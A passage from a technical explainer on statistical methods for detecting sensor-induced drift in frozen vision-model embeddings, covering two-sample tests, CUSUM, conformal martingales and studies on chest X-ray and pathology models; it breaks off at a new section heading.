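|---|---|---|---|---|---|
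| 1 | 3% | 10% | 10% | 3% | 7% |
| 10 | 13% | 23% | 37% | 3% | 30% |
| 100 | 63% | 87% | 100% | 70% | 100% |

Both methods detected the weakest noise barely more often than the 5% expected from false alarms. The strongest noise was easy to detect, but it is about four times what a camera might produce at high gain on a dark night. The other two levels are closer to what an ageing sensor might add.

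Across all kinds of shift, including rotated images and missing classes, the separate KS tests did about as well as MMD despite the Bonferroni correction, which surprised the researchers. They also found a difference they had not created between MNIST's original training and test sets. The split is supposedly random, but the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. The difference did not harm the classifier.

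In 2026, Pullu and colleagues reproduced part of this benchmark using raw pixels from MNIST and CIFAR-10 rather than embeddings. Their detection rates differed from the originals by 3 to 5 percentage points on average. For Gaussian noise, they took the median p-value across both datasets, all three noise strengths and five splits. The table shows the smallest number of images at which this median fell below 0.05.

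| Test | All images noisy | Half noisy | A tenth noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS on each pixel | 50 | 200 | 10,000 |
| MMD (up to 1,000 images) | 1,000 | Not detected | Not detected |

The KS test may have succeeded with 50 images largely because MNIST has a black background. Some corner pixels are exactly zero in every clean image, so even the faintest noise makes about half of their readings nonzero and produces a KS gap of about 0.5. With two windows of 50 images and a correction for 784 pixels, the test can detect a gap of about 0.45 or more. If only half the images are noisy, the gap is 0.25, which 200 images are enough to detect. If a tenth are noisy, the gap is 0.05, and detecting it takes thousands of images. This simple account fits all three results, although CIFAR-10 has no such pixels. Few embeddings contain a number that never varies, so an operator should not expect 50 frames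 to be enough.

The effect of the share of noisy frames is more likely to carry over to a real camera. Hot pixels and high gain mainly affect dark frames, so only a small share of the frames in a window covering whole days may be noisy. Comparing night frames with earlier night frames would bring that share close to 100%.

### Different tests for different changes

Zakharov and colleagues showed in July 2026 that no test is best for every kind of change. They used simulated data, drawing 250 points per window from normal distributions in 2 to 2,500 dimensions. When only the mean differed, the best tests were MMD and Hotelling's T², which measures the distance between means relative to the spread. When only the variance differed, their own test, ASK-NN, did best and MMD came second.

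ASK-NN pools the two windows and counts the reference points whose nearest neighbour is also a reference point. With 250 points per window and no drift, the expected count is about 125. An older test by Norbert Henze adds the number of monitoring points whose nearest neighbour is a monitoring point, which left it with almost no power to detect changes in variance.

The reason is the geometry of high-dimensional space. In 768 dimensions, two reference points with a standard deviation of 1 in each dimension have a squared distance of about $2\times768=1{,}536$. If noise raises the standard deviation of the monitoring points to 1.2, the squared distance is about 1,874 between a reference point and a monitoring point, and about 2,212 between two monitoring points. The nearest neighbour of almost every point is then a reference point. ASK-NN's count rises from 125 to nearly 250. In Henze's test,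 the count for the monitoring points falls from 125 to nearly zero at the same time, so the total barely changes.

Noise can also crowd embeddings together, as Bao and colleagues found with CLIP, and ASK-NN can miss this kind of drift. The monitoring points would then be the nearest neighbours of almost every point, so ASK-NN's count would fall towards zero, but the test raises an alarm only when the count is high. Running the test again with the two windows swapped would fix this. DataEval's nearest-neighbour detector has a similar weakness, since it checks only whether new embeddings lie farther from the reference window than usual. MMD was never far behind the best test in the simulations and responds whether embeddings spread out or crowd together, so it is a reasonable default when the operator does not know how the noise will change them.

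### Early and late layers

The choice of layer can matter more than the choice of test. Kübler and colleagues repeated the Rabanser benchmark with a method that automatically trains a model to separate the two windows. They applied it once to raw pixels and once to the classifier's output probabilities. With 10,000 images, the detection rates for Gaussian noise were:

| Noise | Raw pixels | Output probabilities |
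|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 3% |
| 10 | 83% | 13% |
| 100 | 100% | 90% |

The black pixels of MNIST cannot explain all of this advantage, because MNIST supplied only half of the comparisons. The classifier had evidently learned to ignore weak noise, which helps its accuracy but hides a change in the sensor. The outputs were more useful for detecting other changes. When the researchers removed images of one class, tests on 100 images detected the change 77% of the time from the outputs and 50% from the pixels.

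*MAGDiff* (Arnal, Hensel and colleagues, 2024) tests activations inside the network. In a dense layer, each connection multiplies an incoming activation by a weight. MAGDiff records these products for each image and measures their distance from the average products for each class in the training data. With ten classes, this gives ten numbers per image, and a KS test compares the distribution of each number between the windows.

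When medium Gaussian noise was added to half of the MNIST images, MAGDiff detected the change 61.9% of the time with samples of 100, compared with 1.5% for KS tests on the network's outputs. MAGDiff worked somewhat better on earlier layers. Averaged over noise, blur and geometric changes, its detection rate on MNIST rose from 51.9% for the last dense layer to 56.4% for the third from last. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures, it rose from 44.9% to 53.7%. KS tests on the outputs averaged 46.2% on Fashion-MNIST, slightly better than MAGDiff on the last layer.

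Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, found a different result on larger photographs from ImageNet. They scored each test by how often it ranks a shifted window as more suspicious than an unshifted one, so guessing would score 50%. With windows of 1,000 images, KS tests on the outputs of three networks scored 98% to 100%, while KS tests on their embeddings scored only 79% to 86%. With windows of ten images and a ResNet50 network, the embeddings scored 72% and the outputs 61%. These scores pool noise with rotation, zoom, unfamiliar objects and images altered to fool the network, so they do not contradict the results for noise alone. An operator who is mainly worried about the sensor should test an early layer as well as the final embedding.

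### Losses from compression, pooling and kernel width

PCA can discard the direction in which noise is easiest to detect. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, one that varies with daylight and has a standard deviation of 10, and one with a standard deviation of 0.1. If sensor noise raises the second number by 0.3, the shift is three standard deviations and easy to detect. But the first number accounts for 99.99% of the variance, so using PCA to reduce the embedding to one dimension would keep the first number and drop the second.

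Rabanser and colleagues kept 32 components, which captured about 80% of the variance in CIFAR-10. They acknowledge that the discarded components could contain a shift but think this unlikely unless someone engineers it. The risk may be higher for a fixed street camera than for a varied photo collection, because daylight and traffic account for most of the variation in the camera's frames. Rescaling each number to the same standard deviation before PCA would help there. Random projection, which replaces the original numbers with random mixtures of them, has the opposite problem of diluting a strong signal that is confined to a few numbers. When Pullu and colleagues compressed the pixels to 32 random mixtures, the KS test needed 10,000 images to detect noise that affected every image.

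Averaging over a frame hides local damage in a similar way. If dirt covers 4 of the 432 patches and moves the embedding of each by 1, the frame's average moves by at most 0.009, although a vision transformer passes information between patches, so the damage may also spread to others. The operator could instead test each of the 432 positions separately, with a Bonferroni limit of 0.05/432, or about 0.00012. A permutation test with 999 shuffles could never reach that limit, because its smallest possible p-value is 0.001. Each position would need at least 8,639 shuffles.

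The kernel width determines which differences MMD responds to. In the one-dimensional example, with a width of 1, about 99% of MMD² comes from the change in spread. With a width of 100, about 94% comes from the small shift in the mean, so MMD is little more than a test of means. If the kernel is far too narrow, all embeddings look equally dissimilar and MMD detects almost nothing. The usual width is the median distance between pairs of embeddings. On a street camera, the difference between day and night could inflate this median and make the kernel too wide to detect subtle changes within the night frames.

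Recomputing the width for every batch may contribute to false alarms. On the Trendyol data, exact MMD raised an alarm on 98.4% of the batches that Pullu and colleagues had not altered, even though the same code had worked on the image benchmark. They suspect that small differences in width between batches contributed, but have not tested this. Computing the width once, from the reference window, would at least remove that source of variation.

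## Watching for drift continuously

If a test with a 5% false-alarm rate runs once a day on a camera that never changes, it raises about 18 false alarms a year (365 × 0.05). The first is more likely than not to come within two weeks. A Bonferroni correction for a year of tests would lower the daily false-alarm rate to 0.05/365, or about 0.00014. But a one-sided test of a mean would then raise an alarm only when the mean is 3.6 standard deviations too high, instead of 1.6, so it would miss small changes.

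False alarms also tend to come in runs. Every daily test uses the same reference window, so if that window covered an unusual week, ordinary days will keep looking different from it.

Researchers usually judge a continuous monitor by two averages, as Jiang and Bodenham explain in *Adaptive online kernel changepoint detection* (2026). The average run length is the expected time to a false alarm when nothing changes, and the expected detection delay is the average time from a real change to the alarm. Even with an average run length of two years per camera, a city with 100 such cameras would still get a false alarm about once a week.

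### Many frames, little information

How far apart the monitored frames should be depends on how quickly their correlation fades. Suppose the correlation between neighbouring frames is $\rho$ and fades geometrically with distance. For estimating a mean, $n$ frames are then worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

independent ones. At 25 frames a second and $\rho = 0.99$, the correlation falls to 0.37 after four seconds, which is plausible for people walking through the picture. An hour of video has 90,000 frames but is worth only about 450.

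A test that treats all 90,000 frames as independent underestimates the random error of the mean by a factor of 14, which raises its false-alarm rate from the nominal 5% to about 89%. Keeping one frame every 30 seconds leaves 2,880 frames a day and removes nearly all of the correlation between nearby frames, but not the effects of light and weather, which last for hours or days.

### Adding up small excesses

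CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method that E. S. Page published in 1954. It accumulates small deviations that would be unremarkable on any single day. Let $z_t$ be a summary of day $t$, for example the position of the day's average embedding along a fixed direction, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the reference period. Starting from $S_0 = 0$, the monitor computes

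$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - k)$$

and raises an alarm when $S_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. The allowance $k$ is subtracted each day so that ordinary variation does not pile up. With $k = 0.25$ and daily values of 0.5, −0.1 and 1.2, the sum goes to 0.25, back to 0 and then to 0.95.

Suppose the sensor's ageing moves the daily mean by 0.01 standard deviations a day, and the monitor uses $k = 0.25$ and $h = 8$. Without random variation, $z_t = 0.01t$, so the sum stays at zero through day 25. It then grows by 0.01 on day 26, 0.02 on day 27, and so on. After 40 days of growth it is 0.01 × (40 × 41)/2 = 8.2, so the alarm sounds on day 65, when the mean has moved by 0.65 standard deviations. Random variation usually makes the alarm sound a little earlier, because it keeps the sum above zero on many of the earlier days.

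For independent, normally distributed values, an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund gives the average run length:

$$\text{ARL} \approx \frac{e^{2kb} - 2kb - 1}{2k^2}, \qquad b = h + 1.166$$

Here $b = 9.166$ and the result is about 740 days. This monitor detects only upward drift. A second sum that uses $-z_t$ would detect downward drift, but running both sums cuts the run length in half. The table shows the effect of the threshold.

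| Threshold $h$ | Alarm without random variation | Average time to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Day 57 | 142 days |
| 8 | Day 65 | 740 days |
| 12 | Day 74 | 15.7 years |

Raising the threshold from 8 to 12 delays detection by nine days and makes false alarms almost eight times rarer. A monitor that looks at each day separately needs a limit of three standard deviations to match the run length of 740 days, and with that limit it has only a 50% chance of detecting the drift by about day 95.

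CUSUM minimises the worst-case detection delay for a given run length when the distributions before and after the change are known. Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman point out in *Validity and efficiency of the conformal CUSUM procedure* (2024) that the optimality proofs cover only this case. An ageing camera changes gradually, and its operator knows at best the distribution before the change.

### Last week, last year or installation day

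The calculation assumes that the monitor compares every day with the same reference period. If it instead compares each day with the same day of the previous week, the ageing sensor produces a constant gap of 0.07 standard deviations. The difference between two daily values has a standard deviation of 1.41 in the same units, so the gap is hard to detect. A daily one-sided test at the 5% level would raise an alarm on 5.5% of days, or about 20 times a year, compared with 18 if there were no drift. After five years the mean has moved by 18 standard deviations, and the alarm rate is still 5.5%. A rolling reference detects sudden changes, such as a replaced sensor, but misses slow drift because the reference drifts too.

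A fixed reference keeps the whole drift visible, but it also exposes the monitor to seasonal changes. If temperature and daylight move the daily summary in a yearly wave of one standard deviation either side of its average, and the reference comes from the coldest weeks, the same CUSUM monitor raises an alarm around day 77, even if the camera is working properly.

Comparing each week with the same week a year earlier removes the regular seasonal change and leaves a gap of 3.65 standard deviations at the assumed rate of ageing. However, no comparison is possible for the first year, and an unusually warm April one year makes a normal April the next year look like drift. Matching by conditions is more flexible. The operator could group frames by camera temperature, gain and time of day, and compare each frame only with earlier ones from the same group. Four temperature bands, three gain levels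 and two times of day make 24 groups. At 500 frames each, the reference needs 12,000 well-spaced frames, and the sensor ages during the months it may take to fill the rarest group.

The monitoring window also has to suit the change. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used the hospital records of 143,049 patients in Toronto rather than images. Every day from March 2019 to August 2020, they compared a rolling 14-day window with earlier data, using MMD on the outputs of a model that predicts deaths. A single test of the whole pandemic period found no shift, while the daily tests found one in April 2020, during the first lockdown. About 550 daily tests at the 5% level would give about 27 positive results by chance, and these would cluster because neighbouring windows share 13 of their 14 days. The overlap with the lockdown is therefore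 better evidence of a shift than the p-values alone.

DataEval's tutorial *Monitor shifts in operational data* uses a fixed reference of 5,717 photographs. It divides 5,823 others into five consecutive chunks and adds artificial noise to the last three. MMD² was at most 0.006 in the two clean chunks, below the alarm limit of 0.009, and about 0.1 in the noisy ones. The demonstration is less relevant to sensor noise than it seems, because much of the measured drift may come from lost dark tones. By default, the function that adds the noise also clips values to between 0 and 1, and the tutorial applies it after rescaling the pixels to a range of about −2 to 2.6.

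### Kernel detectors that discard old frames

CUSUM on a single summary can miss changes in the shape or spread of the embeddings. MMD responds to such changes, but computing it from pairs of embeddings takes longer as the record grows. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) avoids this by comparing incoming data with a fixed database of pre-change samples and accumulating the differences as CUSUM does.

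Another solution needs no stored samples. It uses random Fourier features, the random wave functions with which Pullu and colleagues sped up MMD, and replaces an embedding $x$ with the sines and cosines of $r$ random projections:

$$\hat z(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt r}\left(\sin \omega_1^\top x,\ \cos \omega_1^\top x,\ \dots,\ \sin \omega_r^\top x,\ \cos \omega_r^\top x\right)$$

The distance between the average features of two windows approximates their MMD. The device can update an average one frame at a time, so it can discard each frame after using it.

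*NEWMA* (2018), a form of rolling reference, keeps two such averages, one of which discounts old data faster than the other, and raises an alarm when they diverge. If the averages lag the data by 7 and 50 days, the gap between them for the ageing sensor in the example levels off at 0.43 standard deviations.

Kalinke and Gavioli-Akilagun (2025), in *Optimal Online Change Detection via Random Fourier Features*, present a method that doesn't require choosing a window length. At each step, it compares recent blocks of 2, 4, 8 and so on observations with everything before them. The longest blocks cover a large part of the record, so it can still detect slow drift. They also give a proven threshold for any desired run length, but it is cautious. For a run length of 1,000 observations, the threshold is about 6.0. The method would then need roughly 380 noisy frames to detect the change in spread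 from the earlier one-dimensional example, which a single batch test detects with 100. In their experiments, they set the thresholds by simulation instead.

Jiang and Bodenham's method gives older observations less weight in its average when a new observation differs strongly from that average. They compared it with NEWMA, the doubling-block method and MMDEW. MMDEW, a related method from Kalinke, Heyden and colleagues' *Maximum Mean Discrepancy on Exponential Windows for Online Change Detection* (2022), summarises older data in ever larger windows. The comparison used simulated data with 20 independent, normally distributed numbers per observation and a change after 100 observations. All methods had an average run length of about 500.

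| Method | Delay: every mean rises by 1 | Delay: variance falls to 0.3 | Delay: variance rises to 2.5 | Runs with a false alarm before the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive forgetting | 9 | 13 | 6 | 5–6% |
| Doubling blocks | 4 | 25 | 5 | 9–11% |
| MMDEW | 179 | 671 | 2 | 10–17% |
| NEWMA | 764 | 861 | 808 | 38–41% |

If false alarms came at a constant rate, an average run length of 500 would mean that at most 18% of runs had a false alarm in the first 100 observations. NEWMA had one in twice that share of runs, so its false alarms must cluster near the start, which can't be seen from the average run length. Jiang and Bodenham attribute NEWMA's poor results to the short warm-up of 50 observations.

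Their own method can detect a sudden jump in the mean but can miss a slow drift. It monitors the squared length of the average feature vector, which, with the usual Gaussian kernel, depends on how spread out the data are, not on where they are centred. A jump registers only while the average includes both old and new data, because the mixture is more spread out. A mean that moves by 0.01 standard deviations a day would barely change the squared length.

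### Guarantees that hold at every look

A test martingale allows an operator to check for drift as often as desired without increasing the chance of a false alarm. It works like the capital of a gambler who bets against the claim that nothing has changed. Vovk (2019), in *Testing randomness*, reviews the conformal version, which makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. For the camera at the crossing, it would work as follows:

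1. Give each new frame a strangeness score, such as the distance from its embedding to the nearest other embedding.
2. Compute a p-value, the share of all frames so far with a higher score, breaking ties at random. If the frames are independent and nothing has changed, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.
3. Bet on the next p-value before seeing it. One possible bet multiplies the capital by $1.5 - p$, so a p-value of 0.1 raises it by 40% and one of 0.9 lowers it by 40%.
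4. Raise an alarm when the capital, which starts at 1, reaches a threshold $c$.

The average of $1.5 - p$ over evenly spread p-values is 1, so the game is fair and the expected capital stays at 1. A gambler who stops on reaching 100 therefore can't expect to hold more than 1, so the chance of ever reaching 100 is at most 1%. In the same way, with an alarm threshold of $c$, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most $1/c$, however long the monitoring lasts.

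If drift confines the p-values to the range 0 to 0.6, the capital typically grows by about 19% a frame and passes 100 after about 27 frames. Without drift, the same bet shrinks the capital, typically to near 0.01 after 100 frames. If drift starts then, the capital takes twice as long to reach 100. Practical strategies therefore spread the capital over several bets and keep some in reserve.

Vovk notes a common objection that a lifelong limit on false alarms is too strict. A conformal version of CUSUM relaxes this limit by raising an alarm when the capital reaches $c$ times its lowest earlier value. The average gap between false alarms is then at least $c$ observations, and usually much longer.

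Vovk and colleagues also describe a problem they call decay, which arises because each p-value compares a frame with all earlier ones, including those since the change. In their simulations of 1,000 observations before a change and 1,000 after it, the changed data gradually came to look normal and the capital grew more slowly or stopped growing, so an alarm that isn't raised soon after a change may never be raised.

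Confidence sequences give a similar guarantee for an estimate. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one moment, while a confidence sequence has a 95% chance of containing it at every moment. For the running average $\bar z_t$ of independent normal values with a variance of 1, one version excludes a mean of zero when

$$|\bar z_t| \ge \frac{1}{t}\sqrt{(t+20)\,\ln\frac{t+20}{20\,\alpha^2}}$$

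with $\alpha = 0.05$. After 100 days the limit is 0.31, compared with 0.20 for an ordinary interval. If the ageing in the CUSUM example starts on the first day, the noise-free average crosses the limit on day 73. If it starts after a quiet year, the old data dilute the average and the crossing comes 117 days after the start. CUSUM still takes 65 days, because it resets to zero.

### WATCH and harmless changes

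A conformal martingale also raises alarms over harmless changes. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) try to reduce these alarms in *WATCH* by running two martingales side by side. One uses only the inputs. The other uses the model's errors, such as the distance between its prediction and the correct answer, so it needs labels.

When the input martingale crosses a threshold, WATCH trains a classifier to distinguish recent inputs from old ones and uses the classifier to reweight the old data. For example, if night frames have become twice as common, each old night frame counts double. The error martingale then computes its p-values from the weighted data. If its capital still reaches the threshold, either the inputs have changed too much for reweighting to correct or the relation between inputs and correct answers has changed. An alarm from the error martingale while the input martingale stays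 low suggests that the relation has changed.

The researchers measured delays on three tabular datasets whose labels they had artificially altered. In the columns for WATCH and the older test, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%. The last column uses a less strict version of WATCH with an average run length of 20,000 observations.

| Data | WATCH | Older sequential test of the error rate | WATCH, less strict version |
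|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 |

Accepting occasional false alarms shortened the detection delay by only 12% to 18%. On small photographs with artificial corruption, including noise, WATCH raised about a third as many unnecessary alarms as an ordinary conformal martingale when the corruption was mild. For the most severe corruption, its average delay was 130 images, compared with 170 for the martingale.

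Without labels, the operator of the crossing could run only the input martingale, which cannot distinguish harmless drift from harmful drift.

### How autocorrelation breaks the guarantees

These guarantees assume that the order of the observations carries little or no information. An early version of WATCH's theory claimed that they held more broadly, and Prinster and colleagues later corrected it with a counterexample. In it, the first two observations are fair coin flips, each 0 or 1. The third repeats the second if the first two differ, and is another fair flip if they match. Each p-value on its own is evenly spread between 0 and 1, but a low second p-value makes a low third one more likely. A gambler who exploits this expects to gain 8.3% on the third bet even though nothing has changed, so the limit of $1/c$ no longer holds.

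Their corrected theorem requires that each observation depend on earlier ones only through their values, not their order. Video violates this condition because a frame resembles the one just before it far more than one from days earlier. A fixed reference set causes another problem because every p-value depends on the same sample. Prinster and colleagues suggest drawing a new reference sample for each observation or using one so large that its random error no longer matters.

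Day-to-day correlation also affects CUSUM. If the daily values have a correlation of 0.5 from one day to the next, because weather persists, the variance of their sum is about three times what it would be if they were independent. A rough calculation that treats this as extra variance gives a run length of about 50 days instead of 740.

*Model-Free Change Point Detection for Mixing Processes* (Chen, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proves bounds for a kernel version of CUSUM on dependent data. If the dependence fades quickly enough in a strict sense, the run length before a false alarm grows with the threshold $b$ at least as fast as $e^b$, as it does for independent data. Under a weaker condition, the guarantee is only $e^{b^{\gamma/(\gamma+1)}}$, where a larger $\gamma$ means that the dependence fades faster. When $\gamma = 1$, this is $e^{\sqrt b}$, so multiplying the guaranteed run length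 by $e$ means raising the threshold from 25 to 36, compared with 25 to 26 for independent data, leaving constants aside. The detection delay grows in proportion to $b$. The proofs also assume a stable distribution before the change, which a camera exposed to the seasons does not have.

An operator can instead set the threshold by running the monitor on recorded data from a period without known faults. Shuffling whole weeks of this record, rather than single frames, creates many artificial histories while keeping most of the correlation between frames. But one year of video contains only one winter, so it cannot be used to estimate how much winters differ.

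### Memory and computation on the camera

Most of these monitors need little memory compared with the model. The figures in the table are based on embeddings of 768 numbers at four bytes each, reference sets of 500 frames, and 500 random projections.

| Monitor | What the device stores | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM on one summary | One direction and a few numbers | 3 kB |
| Daily MMD with shuffling | 500 reference and 500 recent embeddings, plus their similarities | 7 MB |
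| NEWMA | Random projections and two averages | 1.5 MB |
| Doubling blocks, after a million frames | Random projections and about 20 sums | 1.6 MB |
| Conformal martingale, fixed reference | 500 embeddings | 1.5 MB |
| Conformal martingale, full history at 2,880 frames a day | Every embedding | 3.2 GB a year |

The random projections take 384,000 multiplications per frame. An encoder with 86 million weights that processes 432 patches needs tens of billions, so the monitor adds almost no computation. Jiang and Bodenham found that increasing the number of projections from 500 to 5,000 shortened detection delays only slightly, though their data had 20 dimensions rather than 768.

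Daily MMD also takes little compute, because the device computes the similarities between the 1,000 embeddings once and each shuffle only adds them up differently. Methods that revisit the whole history at every step need more. In Prinster and colleagues' tests, the less strict version of WATCH processed a data stream in under a second, while an older method whose computation grows with the square of the stream's length took 82 to 216 seconds.

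## When embedding drift means worse performance

In the earlier example with two-number embeddings, the head outputs "pedestrian" whenever the first number exceeds 4.6 and ignores the second. If drift moves a frame's embedding from (4.5, 2) to (4.5, 12), the output stays the same. If drift moves it to (4.7, 2) instead, the output becomes "pedestrian". A monitor that measures distance would record the first shift as 50 times larger, although only the second changes the output.

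### Directions that the head ignores

In this example, the second coordinate is a task-null direction, a direction in which an embedding can move without changing any output of the head. In real models, such directions usually run diagonally across many coordinates, but for a linear head a short formula finds them. Let the head turn an embedding $z$ into the outputs $Wz + b$, where $W$ has one row of weights for each output. Moving the embedding by $v$ changes the outputs by $Wv$. To isolate the part of $v$ that has no effect, split it into

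$$v = v_{\text{null}} + W^\top a, \qquad W v_{\text{null}} = 0$$

The second part is a combination of the rows of $W$, which are the only directions the head responds to. Multiplying both sides by $W$ removes $v_{\text{null}}$ and leaves $Wv = WW^\top a$. Solving for $a$ and subtracting gives

$$v_{\text{null}} = v - W^\top (WW^\top)^{+} W v$$

The superscript + marks the pseudoinverse, which equals the ordinary inverse unless some rows of $W$ are linear combinations of others. For a head with a single output and $W = (3, 4)$, a drift of $v = (10, 5)$ gives $Wv = 50$ and $WW^\top = 25$, so $a = 2$ and $v_{\text{null}} = (10, 5) - (6, 8) = (4, -3)$. Moving the embedding any distance along $(4, -3)$ does not change the output, because $3 \times 4 - 4 \times 3 = 0$.

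Most directions in a large embedding are task-null. A linear head with five outputs depends on at most five independent directions in a 1,024-dimensional embedding. A detection head has several layers, so the formula applies only to its first. If that layer reduces 768 numbers to 256, at least 512 dimensions have no effect on the boxes. Landers's bound on the risk of a frozen model also counts only movement that changes the model's score.

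A change that reaches the outputs can still be harmless. If the first number in the example rises from 5 to 8, the score changes but the model still reports a pedestrian.

### Harmless drift in chest X-rays

In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) used the formula to create drift that could not affect a model's outputs. They froze two public networks that detect diseases in chest X-rays, each trained on a different collection. Each network produces an embedding of 1,024 numbers, which its linear head maps to 18 outputs. They tested the networks on images from a third collection and analyzed five findings, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs.

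The researchers used PCA to reduce each embedding to 64 numbers, then monitored the embeddings with MMD. They ran the same test on the five logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Each test compared 200 reference images with 200 monitored ones and used 999 shuffles. On unaltered images, both tests raised false alarms in 3% to 7% of windows.

To create the harmless drift, they took the direction in which the reference embeddings varied most and kept only its task-null part. They then moved every embedding along it by 0.25, 0.5 or 1 times the typical distance of an embedding from the centre. They did this for two networks, and the embedding monitor raised an alarm in all six tests while the output monitor raised none. None of the 18 outputs changed by more than $4.1 \times 10^{-14}$, which is rounding error.

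The researchers altered the embeddings and not the images, so no sensor would produce exactly this drift. Its size was still realistic, since the MMD values fell in the upper part of the range that altered images produced. Drift along four other task-null directions, one of them random, also set off the embedding monitor every time. The monitor failed to detect drift only along a task-null direction outside the 64 PCA components, because PCA had discarded the part of the embedding that changed.

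### Thirty altered versions of the same images

The researchers then altered the X-rays themselves in ten ways, including brightness, blur, rotation and Gaussian noise, at three strengths each. The Gaussian noise had standard deviations of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10. Across both networks, the embedding monitor detected 97% of the changes and the output monitor detected 52%. At the lowest strength, they detected 90% and 45%.

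The output monitor's silence does not prove that the outputs stayed the same. In a further experiment, the researchers shifted all five logits by a fixed amount, using the smallest change to the embedding that would do so:

$$\Delta z = W^\top (WW^\top)^{+} d$$

where $d$ is the desired change in the logits. The output monitor detected only three of these six shifts, while the embedding monitor detected five. With 200 images per window, a real change in the outputs can easily go unnoticed.

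The null formula splits each embedding's movement into the part that affects the analysed outputs and the part that doesn't. For a typical alteration, 13% to 14% of the squared movement lay in the five dimensions that affect these outputs, and the other 87% or so had no effect on the five logits. A random direction would put only 0.5% in those dimensions (5/1,024), so changes to an image affect the outputs far more than random movement of the same size would.

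### Which signals predicted harm

Badea and colleagues measured harm mainly by the rise in the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true label (1 if the disease is present, 0 if it is absent). Lower scores are better. A prediction of 0.8 for a patient who has the disease scores $(0.8 - 1)^2 = 0.04$.

They tested whether a monitor's reading could predict this rise. For each signal, they fitted a line between reading and harm on nine of the ten kinds of alteration in one network, then used it to predict the harm from the tenth kind in the other network. The table gives the line's prediction error divided by the error from simply guessing the average harm in the nine kinds used for fitting, so a value below 1 means the line predicted better than that average. AUROC is the probability that a model scores a random image with the disease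 higher than a random one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. F1 combines the share of positive calls that are right with the share of disease cases that the model finds.

| Signal | Brier score | Calibration error | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, shift of the mean | 1.04 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Embeddings, MMD | 1.11 | 1.03 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Logits, shift of the mean | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 1.09 |
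| Logits, MMD | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Probabilities, shift of the mean | 0.46 | 0.30 | 1.63 | 1.74 |
| Probabilities, MMD | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

The average predicted probability was the best guide to the Brier score and the worst to AUROC and F1. For example, suppose a model gives two healthy patients probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4 and a sick one 0.6. If drift adds 0.2 to all three, the Brier score worsens from 0.12 to 0.19, but AUROC stays at 1 because the order is the same. If drift instead swaps the last two probabilities, the average stays the same but AUROC falls to 0.5.

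The embedding signals predicted AUROC and F1 best, but MMD on the probabilities was almost as good for AUROC and beat the guess on all four measures. This weakens the case for preferring embedding signals when a model has to rank cases or make yes-or-no decisions. Only the Brier results come from an analysis planned in advance with a correction for multiple comparisons. In that analysis, three signals (the two mean shifts of the outputs and MMD on the probabilities) beat both the guess and a second baseline that used only the strength of the alteration.

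The Brier score also depends partly on the signal that predicted it best, because both are computed from the same probabilities. When the researchers trained a model to predict each image's error more directly, from the network's outputs, it explained only 6% to 8% of the variation.

### Weak networks and a second attempt

The study set a quality threshold, an average AUROC of at least 0.75 on unaltered images, and both networks missed it, with 0.733 and 0.714. The plan did not cover this case. The researchers kept the networks, disclosed the decision, and limited their claims to what monitors measure, making none about clinical use. The result for task-null drift follows from algebra, so it holds for a weak network too. The predictions of harm are less certain, because a network that already makes many mistakes may respond to noise differently from a more accurate one.

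They therefore repeated the experiment with two other encoders and heads trained on the same collection as the test images, which reached 0.765 and 0.772. The embedding monitor detected 57 of 60 alterations and the output monitor detected 36. The embedding monitor again detected six cases of task-null drift and the output monitor none. The average probability was again the best predictor of the Brier score, with an error 0.40 times that of the guess. This time the embedding signals also had lower errors than the guess, at 0.54 and 0.59 times its error, so their failure in the first experiment may not be general.

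The second experiment also produced the opposite of task-null drift. When the researchers shifted the logits with the smallest possible change to the embedding, the Brier score worsened. The output monitor detected all four of the larger shifts, but the embedding monitor detected none of them. These shifts were the equivalent of the small move from 4.5 to 4.7 at the crossing.

All of these results come from artificial changes at a single moment. The overall detection rates also combine results for noise with results for rotation, blur and other changes that an ageing sensor would not cause.

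### Two new scanners

Real equipment can cause equally large drift with opposite effects on performance. In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) tested a frozen model that detects tumours in tissue images. The reference images came from three hospitals with the same type of scanner. Two other hospitals each used a different type of scanner and prepared the tissue differently.

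Both new hospitals were about 25 times as far from the reference, measured by MMD, as an ordinary batch of reference images. AUROC fell by about 0.25 at one hospital and rose slightly at the other. The Mahalanobis distance was higher at the hospital where AUROC rose, at about 270 times the normal value, compared with about 130 times at the other.

The model's confidence differed between the two cases. Guan and Zhou measured confidence as twice the average distance between the predicted probability of a tumour and 0.5, so a probability of 0.8 counts as 0.6. This index fell by 0.05 to 0.06 at the hospital where the model got worse and rose by 0.09 to 0.12 at the other. The pattern held in all 20 batches from each hospital, but these batches are not independent evidence. One hospital supplied only 34,904 images for 20 batches of 5,000, so its batches must overlap. The study is effectively a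 comparison of two hospitals, and differences in tissue preparation prevent it from isolating the scanner's effect. It is still closer to replacing the camera at the crossing than any experiment with synthetic noise is.

### Drift in a hospital during the pandemic

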